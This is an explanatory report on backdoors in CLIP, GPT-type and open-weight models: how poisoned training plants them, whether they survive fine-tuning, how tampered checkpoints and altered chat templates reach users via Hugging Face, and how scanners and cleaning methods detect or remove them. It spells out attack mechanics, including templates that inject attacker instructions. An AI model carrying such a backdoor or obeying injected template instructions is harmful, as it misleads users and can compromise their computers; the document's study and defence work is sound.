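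In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors directly into one of Anthropic's Claude models, and safety training failed to remove them. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those trained to reason privately before answering, and supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for small models. Model size may therefore affect whether a backdoor survives, although Hu and colleagues' results on size conflict with those of Graf and colleagues.

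The table's last row shows that long enough training can remove a backdoor even when that isn't its purpose, so the persistence results are less conclusive than they look. The agents that leaked data after 5,000 clean examples might have stopped after 100,000, and testing this would take little compute.

A larger dose of poison helps a backdoor survive, but dose doesn't fully explain which backdoors do. The backdoors that vanished under Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO came from at most 180 poisoned examples, while Hu and colleagues used about half a million documents. Yet the backdoor that survived GRPO needed only 200 poisoned examples. Dose seems to matter most near the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that a tenth of their usual amount worked about as well for gibberish, but a tenth of Hu and colleagues' usual amount, with the rare characters, left almost no backdoor.

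A rare trigger string is more likely to survive fine-tuning because clean data seldom contain it, which Kurita and colleagues relied on, but it can be harder to plant. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of their web data, a meaningful trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that file paths worked far better as triggers than rare characters did, and that paths absent from the poisoned documents worked as well as those in them.

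How the poisoned documents present the backdoor may matter even more. Hu and colleagues compared documents that showed an assistant obeying the trigger with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. With a file path as the trigger and the same dose and later training, the final success rates at 4 billion weights were 3.2% for the demonstrations and 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that a stated rule becomes something like a belief, which clean conversations don't contradict, while a demonstrated response is easy to overwrite. But success was low for both designs before supervised fine-tuning, because the models didn't yet know the chat format. The demonstrations may never have carried over to that format, leaving clean training little to overwrite.

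Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than GPT-3 or today's largest. To avoid the cost of separate large-scale experiments, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers insert harmless backdoors at several doses into large training runs they already plan to do, then measure which ones remain at the end. This would add almost nothing to the cost of each run.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

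Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, but it can also activate one. Research presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 describes a backdoor that is inactive in the published checkpoint and starts to work only once the user fine-tunes the model. A user who tested the checkpoint before fine-tuning would therefore not find the backdoor. This attack is possible with CLIP or any other open-weight model, but only OpenAI could have tried it on GPT-3.

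Clean training can also activate a backdoor that wasn't specially designed for this. Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly worked in the pretrained model but appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned the chat format in which agents receive requests. It therefore makes sense to test a model after the last stage of training, and again after any later change.

A further danger, Sanderson and colleagues argue, is that safety training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that poisoning two training stages can work better than poisoning either one alone. In the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean DPO, and poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave 92.8% success. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preferences gave 100%. With PPO, the attack worked on the larger models only when both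 stages were poisoned.

This shows that a developer who checks each dataset separately could underestimate the risk. It doesn't show that a backdoor can return after clean safety training, because the second stage in these tests was also poisoned, with no clean stage in between. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between two poisoned ones in Llama 3, the later poison could not revive the backdoor. "Eliminated" may therefore be the more accurate word, at least for this kind of backdoor.

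### Side effects that give a backdoor away

A backdoor that survives adaptation can also appear in systems where its effects make no sense. In *The Ripple Effect*, for example, an altered BERT model sorted encyclopedia entries under "Animal".

A backdoor that partly survives can also be conspicuous. After safety training, Zhang and colleagues' models didn't give harmful answers, but they often broke down into rambling when the trigger was present. An attacker would then have lost the behaviour they wanted, and anyone who happened to type the trigger would notice the rambling.

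Ordinary performance tests reveal much less. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

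## How tampered models reach users, and what has been found so far

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning does no harm until somebody runs the model, so a third party who tampers with a checkpoint has to get other people to run it. Attackers distributed malicious model packages through Hugging Face several times in 2026. In the best-documented cases, they put the malicious part in code or settings packaged with the model rather than in its weights.

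### From the developer to the user

An open-weight model can pass through several hands before anyone uses it.

| Stage | Who could alter the model | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains and releases it | An employee or intruder, or an outsider who poisons the training data | The developer, if it tests for backdoors |
| A hub hosts the files | The account's owner, or anyone who takes over the account | Someone who compares the files with an older copy |
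| Somebody publishes a fine-tuned, quantized or converted copy | Whoever makes the copy | Hardly anyone, since an honest copy also differs from the original |
| A company builds it into an application | The company's staff, or an intruder | The company's testers, if they happen to try the trigger |
| People use the application | Nobody, though their inputs may contain the trigger | A user who gets a strange answer and reports it |

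Copies of a model look like the easiest place to tamper with it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that language model developers typically release full-precision weights, which volunteers convert into the quantized files that people run. Most of these files use GGUF, a format that packs a quantized model and its settings into a single file. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

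Someone who downloads a volunteer's quantized copy of a model can't check it against the developer's original, because quantization changes the weights even without tampering. They could quantize the original themselves, but then they wouldn't need the volunteer's copy. Many people rely on the download count instead, which Fogel and colleagues describe as an informal sign of safety.

A tampered CLIP can reach users the same way. A company building a photo search engine might use OpenAI's file, an exact copy such as Cubert's, or a version converted to run in a web browser. The company can check an exact copy by comparing its hash with the original's, but a converted file has a different hash even if nobody has tampered with it. The search engine's users probably don't know that it contains CLIP. If a marked photograph came up in the wrong search, they would take it for an ordinary mistake.

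GPT-3 never went through a hub, so its users had to trust only OpenAI and the company whose application they were using.

### Three different kinds of tampering

News reports and security companies often use "backdoor" for several kinds of tampering that work differently, including malicious code, backdoors in the weights and changed chat templates. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, for example, is about models that misbehave when a trigger appears, but its evidence of the danger includes a count of models that contained malicious code. The security company JFrog found 400 of these among more than a million models on Hugging Face.

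| | Backdoor in the weights | Code that runs on loading | Changed chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the numbers themselves | In an unsafe weights file, or in a script or settings file beside it | In the model's settings |
| When it acts | When an input contains the trigger | When someone loads the model | When someone sends a message, sometimes only if it contains a trigger |
| What it attacks | The model's output | The computer | The model's output, and through an agent the computer |
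| Does a safe weights format stop it? | No | Only if the code is in the weights file | No |
| Does fine-tuning remove it? | Sometimes | No, the code has already run | No, unless the user also replaces the template |

The risk that loading a model will run harmful code comes partly from pickle, an older file format for saving Python objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. The computer has to carry out these instructions to load the file, and they can include calls to other programs. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only a header and blocks of numbers. The header gives the name, shape and position of each block, and the loading program copies the numbers into memory without running anything from the file.

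A backdoor in the weights doesn't need to run anything from the file, because it consists of ordinary numbers. Take an invented layer that computes

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A clean model might have the weights $(0.8,\ 0)$ and a backdoored one $(0.8,\ 5)$. Both are valid pairs of numbers, and they give the same output whenever $x_2=0$. The loading program has no grounds for rejecting the 5. Someone could save a CLIP encoder altered by BadEncoder as a safetensors file in the same way, and it would load as smoothly as OpenAI's. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, put this neatly when they distinguish a model that is safe to load from one that is safe to run.

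Even the protection against malicious code has gaps. Some models come with their own Python scripts, and a safe weights file doesn't protect a user who allows those scripts to run. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) describe this as a critical security concern across model-sharing platforms in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. In June 2026, the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's main software library that let a model's configuration file run code on loading even when the user had switched off model-supplied code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026).

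Chat templates need more explanation. People send a chat model separate messages, but the model continues a single text. The chat template is a short program that joins the messages into that text and adds markers to show who wrote what. Let $T(m)$ be the text that the original template makes from a conversation $m$. Fogel and colleagues' altered template $T'$ produces

$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau\\[2pt] T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

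where $\tau$ is the trigger and $\pi$ an instruction from the attacker, which goes at the front of the text. If the trigger were "savings account", a user who asked about savings accounts might get an answer recommending the attacker's website. The chat window would show only the user's question and the answer. The model itself would be working properly, since it would be following an instruction that appeared to come from whoever set it up.

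An altered chat template can behave just like a backdoor in the weights, even when the weights are clean. CLIP has no chat template because it doesn't hold conversations, and GPT-3's customers received no files that a third party could have altered.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation near the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but also told users to run a script, which on Windows computers installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

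The fake reached first place on the list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The download count is also hard to believe, because it averages more than 13,000 an hour, about 40% of the rate for the smaller version of CLIP, and many of that model's downloads are probably automated.

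So the 244,000 figure is better evidence of how easily an attacker can fake popularity than of how many people the attack harmed. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April with nearly the same script. Most of the repository names included a well-known model, such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

### The imitation Qwen2 models

In October 2026 Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) puts the total at more than 32,000 downloads. One repository, which contained no model, accounted for 28,412 of these. Users who allowed its Python code to run got a program that mined cryptocurrency on their graphics processors. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

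Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the main repository because they scanned for known malware and dangerous file formats and didn't detect what the Python code would do. Pluto found the first wave of fakes through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days.

Pluto warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. It estimates that the attacker earned about $5,000 in the main cryptocurrency wallet, or about 16 cents per download, which also suggests a modest number of victims.

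A smaller fake had used the same disguise in March. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model that was just one small pickle file with no real weights. The file gave the attacker control of the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and at that point every scanner on the site had either found no problem or not yet finished.

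### Malspark's scan of 3.27 million repositories

The largest search covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün (2026) published the results for the security project Malspark in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the following day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total. The title calls these downloads "victims", but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

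Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, had 1,488 and 458 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). After the weights in each file, the attacker had added a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the program did nothing on its own. On 26 November the attacker changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program. Anyone who had downloaded the files earlier had the program but not the changed template.

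The account's owner turned a dormant package into a working attack after people had started using it. A company that tested the model in early November and downloaded it again at the end of the month would have received a different version under the same name.

The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had 482 downloads and contained no hidden program. When a user's message included a common phrase, their templates added a fake instruction to download and run the attacker's script. The attack worked only if the model was running as an agent that could issue commands on the user's computer.

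The safetensors loader would have rejected a weights file with extra data at the end, but it would not have stopped the altered templates, because models in that format store them in a separate file.

黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026) reports that the five models had 2,807 downloads when Hugging Face took them down. All five were offline by 29 November. On the same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one malicious file on Ollama, another site for sharing models, with 173 downloads. Removing a model from one site doesn't remove it from others, or from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

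Düzgün's count of five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, far lower than the one in 2,500 that JFrog's older count implies. But the two counts measure different things. Düzgün's covers malicious GGUF models that were still online, so it leaves out fakes that relied on Python code, like those Pluto reported, and anything Hugging Face had already removed.

### What researchers have demonstrated

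Fogel and colleagues first published their study of altered chat templates in February 2026, nine months before Malspark's scan. They tested 18 models from seven families, using four programs for running them. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the altered templates made the models include a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, there was no measurable loss of quality. Hugging Face's automatic scans passed all the altered files.

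Editing the template takes less work than changing the weights and is more precise, because the attacker doesn't have to train the model and can state the desired behaviour in plain words instead of teaching it through examples. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better may be easier to exploit this way. But the attack is also easier to find and undo, because the added lines, fewer than ten in their tests, are readable text, and restoring the original template removes them completely. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across all the GGUF files on Hugging Face, which seems few enough for the hub to review.

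Other demonstrations did change the weights. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to write insecure code. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* recounts that she began with a harmless test, teaching a model to name variables in one style even when the user asked for another. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the machine using it. Digital Trends reports that the work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and that larger models were easier to poison.

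Ten examples is fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues used to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo, and far fewer than the 1,000 or so in *SilentCall*. The comparison is loose, because the behaviours differ and Paxton-Fear controlled all of the training. Digital Trends doesn't mention a trigger. Without one, the model would write insecure code for everyone, which is easier to plant than a true backdoor and easier to catch, since any programmer who reviews the code might spot the flaw. Digital Trends also gives no result after further fine-tuning, so her test is good evidence that such tampering takes few examples, but not that it survives further fine-tuning.

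AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test in which a researcher used a single adapter to backdoor each of five open-weight models of different designs. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models inserted the malicious code every time they received such a request and behaved normally on every task tested outside the kernel. A company using one of these models for its website would never have activated the backdoor, so its good experience would give a kernel developer no reason to trust the model.

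Two of Paxton-Fear's colleagues at Semgrep argue that public weights do little to help anyone predict what a model will do. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that users don't need to reverse-engineer a model if they can establish where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. Those checks would catch a third party's tampering, but they would miss a backdoor in the developer's own release unless outsiders could also repeat the training.

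### Easier methods, or backdoors that nobody notices

None of these investigators reported a tampered copy of CLIP, or a backdoor that a real attacker had planted in the weights of a widely used model. Haryati and Zychlinski's review of earlier work cites malicious models from public hubs, but those ran code when loaded. The backdoors in weights that it cites were researchers' demonstrations.

One explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Paxton-Fear spent less than $100, but a backdoor in the weights is harder to profit from than ordinary malware. If 1,000 people run a package containing malware that works on their computers, the attacker gets access to 1,000 machines. If the package contains a backdoor instead, and only 1% of systems ever receive the trigger, as in the earlier estimate of reach, the attacker affects ten. A wrong label or a strange answer is also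 worth money only in particular circumstances, while stolen passwords are easy to use or sell.

Some attackers use Hugging Face to spread malware without using a model at all. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 pages on the site that advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors to password-stealing software. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* adds that the attackers created at least 201 model repositories, some empty. JFrog thinks they expected the pages to last only a few days. A backdoor would be little use to them, because it has no effect until somebody builds an application with the model and a trigger arrives.

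The history of chat templates also supports this explanation. Düzgün notes that in July 2025 Pillar Security showed how to hide instructions in GGUF templates, and by November 2026 real attackers were doing it. Gu and colleagues demonstrated backdoors in downloaded networks in 2017, and Jia and colleagues did so for CLIP in 2021. If backdoors in weights suited ordinary criminals as well as altered templates do, someone would probably have caught such an attack by now.

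Attackers might also have planted backdoors that nobody has noticed. Investigators have mostly found tampering that leaves something readable, such as a script or a template. Düzgün's clean-up tool, for instance, removes hidden data and altered templates but leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. Malware also tends to cause visible activity. Pluto saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining cryptocurrency together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. An administrator would see no comparable activity when a backdoored classifier mislabels one marked picture.

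How much the lack of known cases proves depends on how likely investigators are to notice each one. If attackers had planted ten backdoors and investigators had an independent chance $q$ of noticing each, the chance that they would have noticed none is

$$(1-q)^{10}$$

If the chance of detecting each backdoor is $q=0.5$, the chance of finding none of ten hidden backdoors is about 0.1%, so finding none would be strong evidence that there aren't ten. That chance rises to about 60% if $q=0.05$, and finding none would then be very weak evidence. Nobody has measured $q$, but for weights it is probably closer to 0.05. Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight language models only in February 2026, and it can't detect every kind, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

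The first explanation fits criminals who want money quickly, and they account for most of the real cases here. It fits an attacker with one valuable target, such as a rival company's content filter or a government's image-analysis system, much less well. That attacker might accept a long wait to stay hidden, and would have no reason to publish thousands of fake repositories that invite investigation.

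## What a user can check before trusting a checkpoint

Results from Bansal and colleagues suggest that a company could test a downloaded CLIP model on thousands of its own pictures and learn almost nothing about whether it has a backdoor. They fine-tuned one of OpenAI's CLIP checkpoints on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, a drop that fine-tuning on clean data could easily cause. When they added the trigger to the test pictures, the model labelled 94.6% of them "banana".

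Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because their pictures don't contain the trigger. If some did, accuracy would fall by at most their share of the test set. For example, if five of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures happened to include the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice. A larger test set wouldn't help if its pictures came from the same ordinary sources.

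A user has to guess the trigger or find some other sign of the backdoor. How well that works depends on whether they have the training data, the weights or only the model's outputs.

### Searching the training data

Developers who train their own CLIP-type model can look for poisoned pairs in the data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that these pairs stand out once a model has trained on them. In the model's representations, pictures with the trigger are close to each other and far from everything else. But poisoned pictures are rare. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned picture in a random sample of 2,048 has about an 81% chance of being the only one, in which case it is far from every other picture in the sample.

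The score they use compares a picture's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from picture $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the sample, and $N_k(x)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

The score uses $k = 16$. A score near 1 means that the region around $x$ is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. If $x$'s 16th-nearest neighbour were at a distance of 0.9, and each neighbour's own 16th-nearest neighbour were at 0.3, the score would be 3.

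Huang and colleagues tested this on the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that they could still download. They used a ResNet-50 and put the same kind of checkerboard patch as Carlini and Terzis on 0.01% of the pictures. A random poisoned picture scored higher than a random clean one 99.86% of the time. Catching 95% of the poisoned pairs meant flagging only 0.25% of the clean ones, so the developer would discard about 5,750 clean pairs to remove about 220 of the 230 poisoned ones.

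Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, not counting the 100 or so GPU-hours spent training the model that supplies the embeddings. The developer then has to remove the suspicious pairs and retrain from scratch, so the defence roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Huang and colleagues suggest searching with a ResNet-50 even if the final model will use a different encoder. For anyone training a large Vision Transformer, the first run would then use much less compute than the second.

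Removing the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retraining cut the patch's success rate from 100% to zero, and those of most other triggers to below 1%. The exceptions were a photo filter that changes the colours of the whole picture, which still worked 9.6% of the time, and an attack with several triggers and targets, which worked 15% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, partly because many of the discarded images were useless, such as those that only showed a notice that the original picture was no longer available.

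The search works less well when the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already name the target, such as real photos of bananas. To catch 95% of these poisoned pictures with a ResNet-50, a developer would have to discard 11% of the clean data. With a Vision Transformer, the developer would have to discard 79%, which makes the search useless. However, the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that encoder.

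Only OpenAI could run this search on the data behind CLIP or GPT-3. A search of the original data would also miss any backdoor that a third party added to the finished weights.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

The same search also found similar pictures that appeared 798 times in the unpoisoned dataset with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Huang and colleagues suspected that models trained on this data had accidentally learned the cake as a trigger.

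To test this, they used an optimisation method to find a pattern that would pull other pictures towards that caption. The pattern worked on 92.4% of ImageNet pictures in their own model and 98.9% in a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP. OpenCLIP had trained that model on a related set of 12 million pairs.

An optimised pattern can also fool a model that has no backdoor, so the researchers ran the same search twice with "great white shark" as the target. Those patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of pictures. The cake pattern worked much more often, though the comparison favours it somewhat because its search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values.

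The cake trigger seems to be accidental, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, but an attacker who discovered it could use it as one. Such triggers can also make a scanner flag a clean checkpoint.

### Cleaning a model by fine-tuning

A user who has the weights but not the training data can try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. CleanCLIP, the method that Bansal and colleagues developed, fine-tunes the model on clean image-text pairs with two losses:

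$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda L_{\text{self}}$$

CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model with two losses. The first is CLIP's usual contrastive loss. The second pulls the representation of each picture towards that of a distorted or recoloured copy, and the representation of each caption towards that of a reworded copy. The backdoor depends on a false link between a pattern in the images and a word in the captions. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that training images and text separately would weaken this link.

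Both losses were needed to weaken the attack while keeping most of the model's accuracy. The tests used a small model pretrained on poisoned data, in which a patch trigger worked 99.9% of the time. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone left that rate at 99.8%. The second loss alone reduced it to 0.9% but also cut ordinary accuracy from 19% to 13%. Using both reduced it to 10.5% and kept accuracy at 18%. On the altered OpenAI checkpoint, CleanCLIP reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17%, with accuracy of 57%.

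Labelled pictures worked better. Fine-tuning the small model's image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photographs removed the patch backdoor completely. But this produces a classifier for a fixed list of classes, so it doesn't help someone who wants to keep using CLIP for zero-shot classification or search.

The attacker can also choose a trigger that CleanCLIP handles badly. Singh and colleagues replaced the random noise in two standard triggers with coloured stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked". They suspect CleanCLIP worked on noise because its distorted training pictures contain something similar, whereas stripes and letters survive the distortion. Giving the second loss more weight didn't help. Adding stripes to the distortions removed one striped trigger, but the text trigger still worked, and a defender can't include every pattern an attacker might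 use.

Their own method, Perturb and Recover, makes no assumptions about the trigger. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the suspect model while the contrastive loss keeps pictures and captions matched. For each encoder, the average squared distance between old and new embeddings is

$$S = 2 - 2\cos(\text{new},\ \text{old})$$

where the cosine is averaged over the clean examples. Training rewards a larger $S$ until it reaches a threshold, which they set at 2.15. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures with the trigger that CLIP's ViT-B/32 classified as the attacker's target.

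| Trigger | Before cleaning | After CleanCLIP | After Perturb and Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Patch of stripes | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes over the whole picture | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangles over the whole picture | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

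Perturb and Recover is clearly better, but it leaves some backdoors partly working, and how well it works depends on how people use the model. After cleaning, the triangles still worked as a trigger 15.9% of the time in image classification, but when the model had to find captions for a picture, the attacker's caption appeared in the top five 91.5% of the time. Both methods lowered ordinary accuracy by about four or five percentage points.

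More aggressive cleaning removes more of the backdoor. With 500,000 computer-generated image-text pairs, Singh and colleagues reduced the striped patch's success rate to 3.7%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped from 59.8% to 48.0%.

Meeting the threshold also makes embeddings stored from the old model incompatible with the new one. At an $S$ of 2.15, the average cosine between old and new embeddings is about −0.08, so they are roughly at right angles. A company that had stored millions of CLIP embeddings for photo search would have to recompute them all, just as it would after full retraining.

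Ten passes over 250,000 pairs would take about 20 V100 GPU-hours on CLIP's largest Vision Transformer, or $20 at the price assumed earlier. A harder problem is knowing when to stop. The researchers could measure attack success because they had planted the trigger, and they chose their threshold by testing it on the striped patch. A user sees only the loss of accuracy and can't tell whether the attack now works 0.1% of the time or 50%.

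If the only worry is that a third party's copy of CLIP has a backdoor, the user can download OpenAI's file instead of cleaning the copy. Cleaning makes more sense when the copy has extra training that the user wants to keep, or when the original may contain the backdoor.

### Scanning the weights

Scanners check a model for backdoors. Neural Cleanse and MNTD examine a finished classifier, and both failed to detect BadEncoder. Newer scanners examine the encoder directly.

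DECREE (2023) checks image encoders for backdoors by searching for a small pattern that makes many different pictures produce almost the same embedding. A clean encoder should need a large pattern for this, so a very small one suggests a backdoor. The user needs the weights and some unlabelled pictures, but not the training data or any knowledge of the attacker's target. A trigger spread faintly over the whole picture would be harder to detect, because there may be no small pattern to find.

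DECREE doesn't cover triggers in text, which could affect image generators that use CLIP's text encoder. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a scanner for these triggers. They found that a trigger word in a backdoored text encoder attracts most of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others. As a result, all the words in the sentence end up with nearly identical embeddings.

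A text trigger is hard to search for directly because there are $V^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Wang and colleagues search for an embedding instead of a word. Their program inserts an extra embedding into ordinary sentences and adjusts it until the words' embeddings become alike and the sentence's meaning changes. It also compares the suspect encoder with a reference model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and favours embeddings that affect the two differently.

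The scanner was tested on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones, based on CLIP and two related models. Each scan took about five and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card. In one of the two attack settings for CLIP, with 300 encoders of each kind, the scanner detected 275 of the backdoored encoders (91.7%) and wrongly flagged 40 clean ones, so 87.3% of the encoders it flagged had a backdoor.

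A false-alarm rate of 13% is a serious problem on a model hub, where most models presumably have no backdoor. If one encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 would produce about 133 false alarms and probably catch the one real case. Someone would then have to investigate about 134 models without knowing what to look for. For SigLIP, the scanner raised no false alarms but missed about one backdoored encoder in five.

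Some false alarms come from clean models that behave as if they had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues found an embedding in OpenAI's official CLIP that made an image generator produce nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt was. They treat this as a natural weakness. It may be impossible to type the embedding into a prompt, because an optimised embedding need not correspond to any word. They try to exclude such cases by having their scanner check how smoothly the loss changes around the embedding, since it tends to change more smoothly around deliberately trained backdoors.

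The scanner also assumes that the reference model is clean. If OpenAI's CLIP had contained a backdoor, comparing a fine-tuned copy with the original would make the backdoor harder to find, because both models would respond to the trigger the same way. The method covers only fixed triggers that lead to the same target regardless of the surrounding text.

Microsoft's scanner for GPT-type models relies partly on memorisation. Language models can reproduce fragments of their training text, and a backdoored one may reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts such fragments, tries them as triggers, and ranks them by how much they disturb the model's attention and outputs. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

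Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that made the model add a different flaw to each program would presumably be harder to detect. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so OpenAI could run something like it on GPT-3 but a customer could not.

### Checking inputs and outputs

Some defences treat the model as a black box and check each input as it arrives for signs that it is activating a backdoor. They don't test whether the model itself has one.

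*The Platonic Defense*, by Chen and colleagues, compares a suspect encoder with independently trained ones and needs only the encoders' embeddings. A small network learns from clean pictures which combinations of embeddings normally occur together, then scores each new picture by how unusual its combination is. A second version tries to repair the suspicious embedding by moving it towards one that fits the others.

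In tests with two attacks on CLIP, the repair reduced attack success to zero on average, meaning that pictures with the trigger no longer got the attacker's label. But only 55% of them got the right label, compared with 64% of ordinary pictures.

Chen and colleagues also tested the defence with four reference encoders, some of which the attacker had compromised. With one compromised, the attack usually still failed, but when that one was Google's SigLIP2, the attack succeeded 25.7% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell from 62.5% to 32.7%. With all four compromised, the attack always succeeded. Compromising several checkpoints would be difficult for someone who tampers with finished files, but it might be easier for an outsider who poisons widely used web data, because several developers could train on the same pictures.

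CLIPGuard needs no reference encoders. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* explains how it looks for the part of a picture that has too much influence. It covers one square of the picture at a time and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$\Delta_i = \lVert e_i - e_0\rVert$$

Here $e_0$ is the embedding of the whole picture and $e_i$ is its embedding with square $i$ covered. CLIPGuard then isolates the objects in the most influential squares and replaces each with plausible background. If removing an object changes the embedding a lot and makes the picture match its predicted labels much less closely, CLIPGuard treats the object as a trigger and passes on the edited picture.

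Across the tests, the lowest reported attack success rate was 1.05%, and the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures was 86.34%. These are best results, not averages. The tests used two datasets with ten classes each, and the researchers poisoned 10% of the training images, far more than an outsider could probably poison on the web.

Covering the main subject of a clean photo also moves its embedding a lot, so CLIPGuard uses thresholds to distinguish a trigger, such as a sticker, from an ordinary subject, such as a dog. At least one threshold depends on the dataset, and a user with no clean pictures or known triggers would have trouble setting the thresholds. CLIPGuard also needs the embeddings, so it wouldn't work with a service that returned only labels.

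### What GPT-3's customers could learn

GPT-3's customers could send text and examine the replies. They could measure how well the model did their task and repeat the same prompts every week to see whether its behaviour had changed. If they suspected a phrase, they could compare the replies to prompts with and without it.

Finding an unknown trigger phrase is much harder. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so trying every one-token trigger would take 50,000 prompts. Trying every two-token trigger would take 2.5 billion, which would cost $2.5 million at an assumed tenth of a cent per prompt. Three-token triggers would cost about $125 billion. Even then, the customer would have to recognise the result as a backdoor. A trigger that made the model write gibberish would be obvious, but one that made it recommend a certain company might not be.

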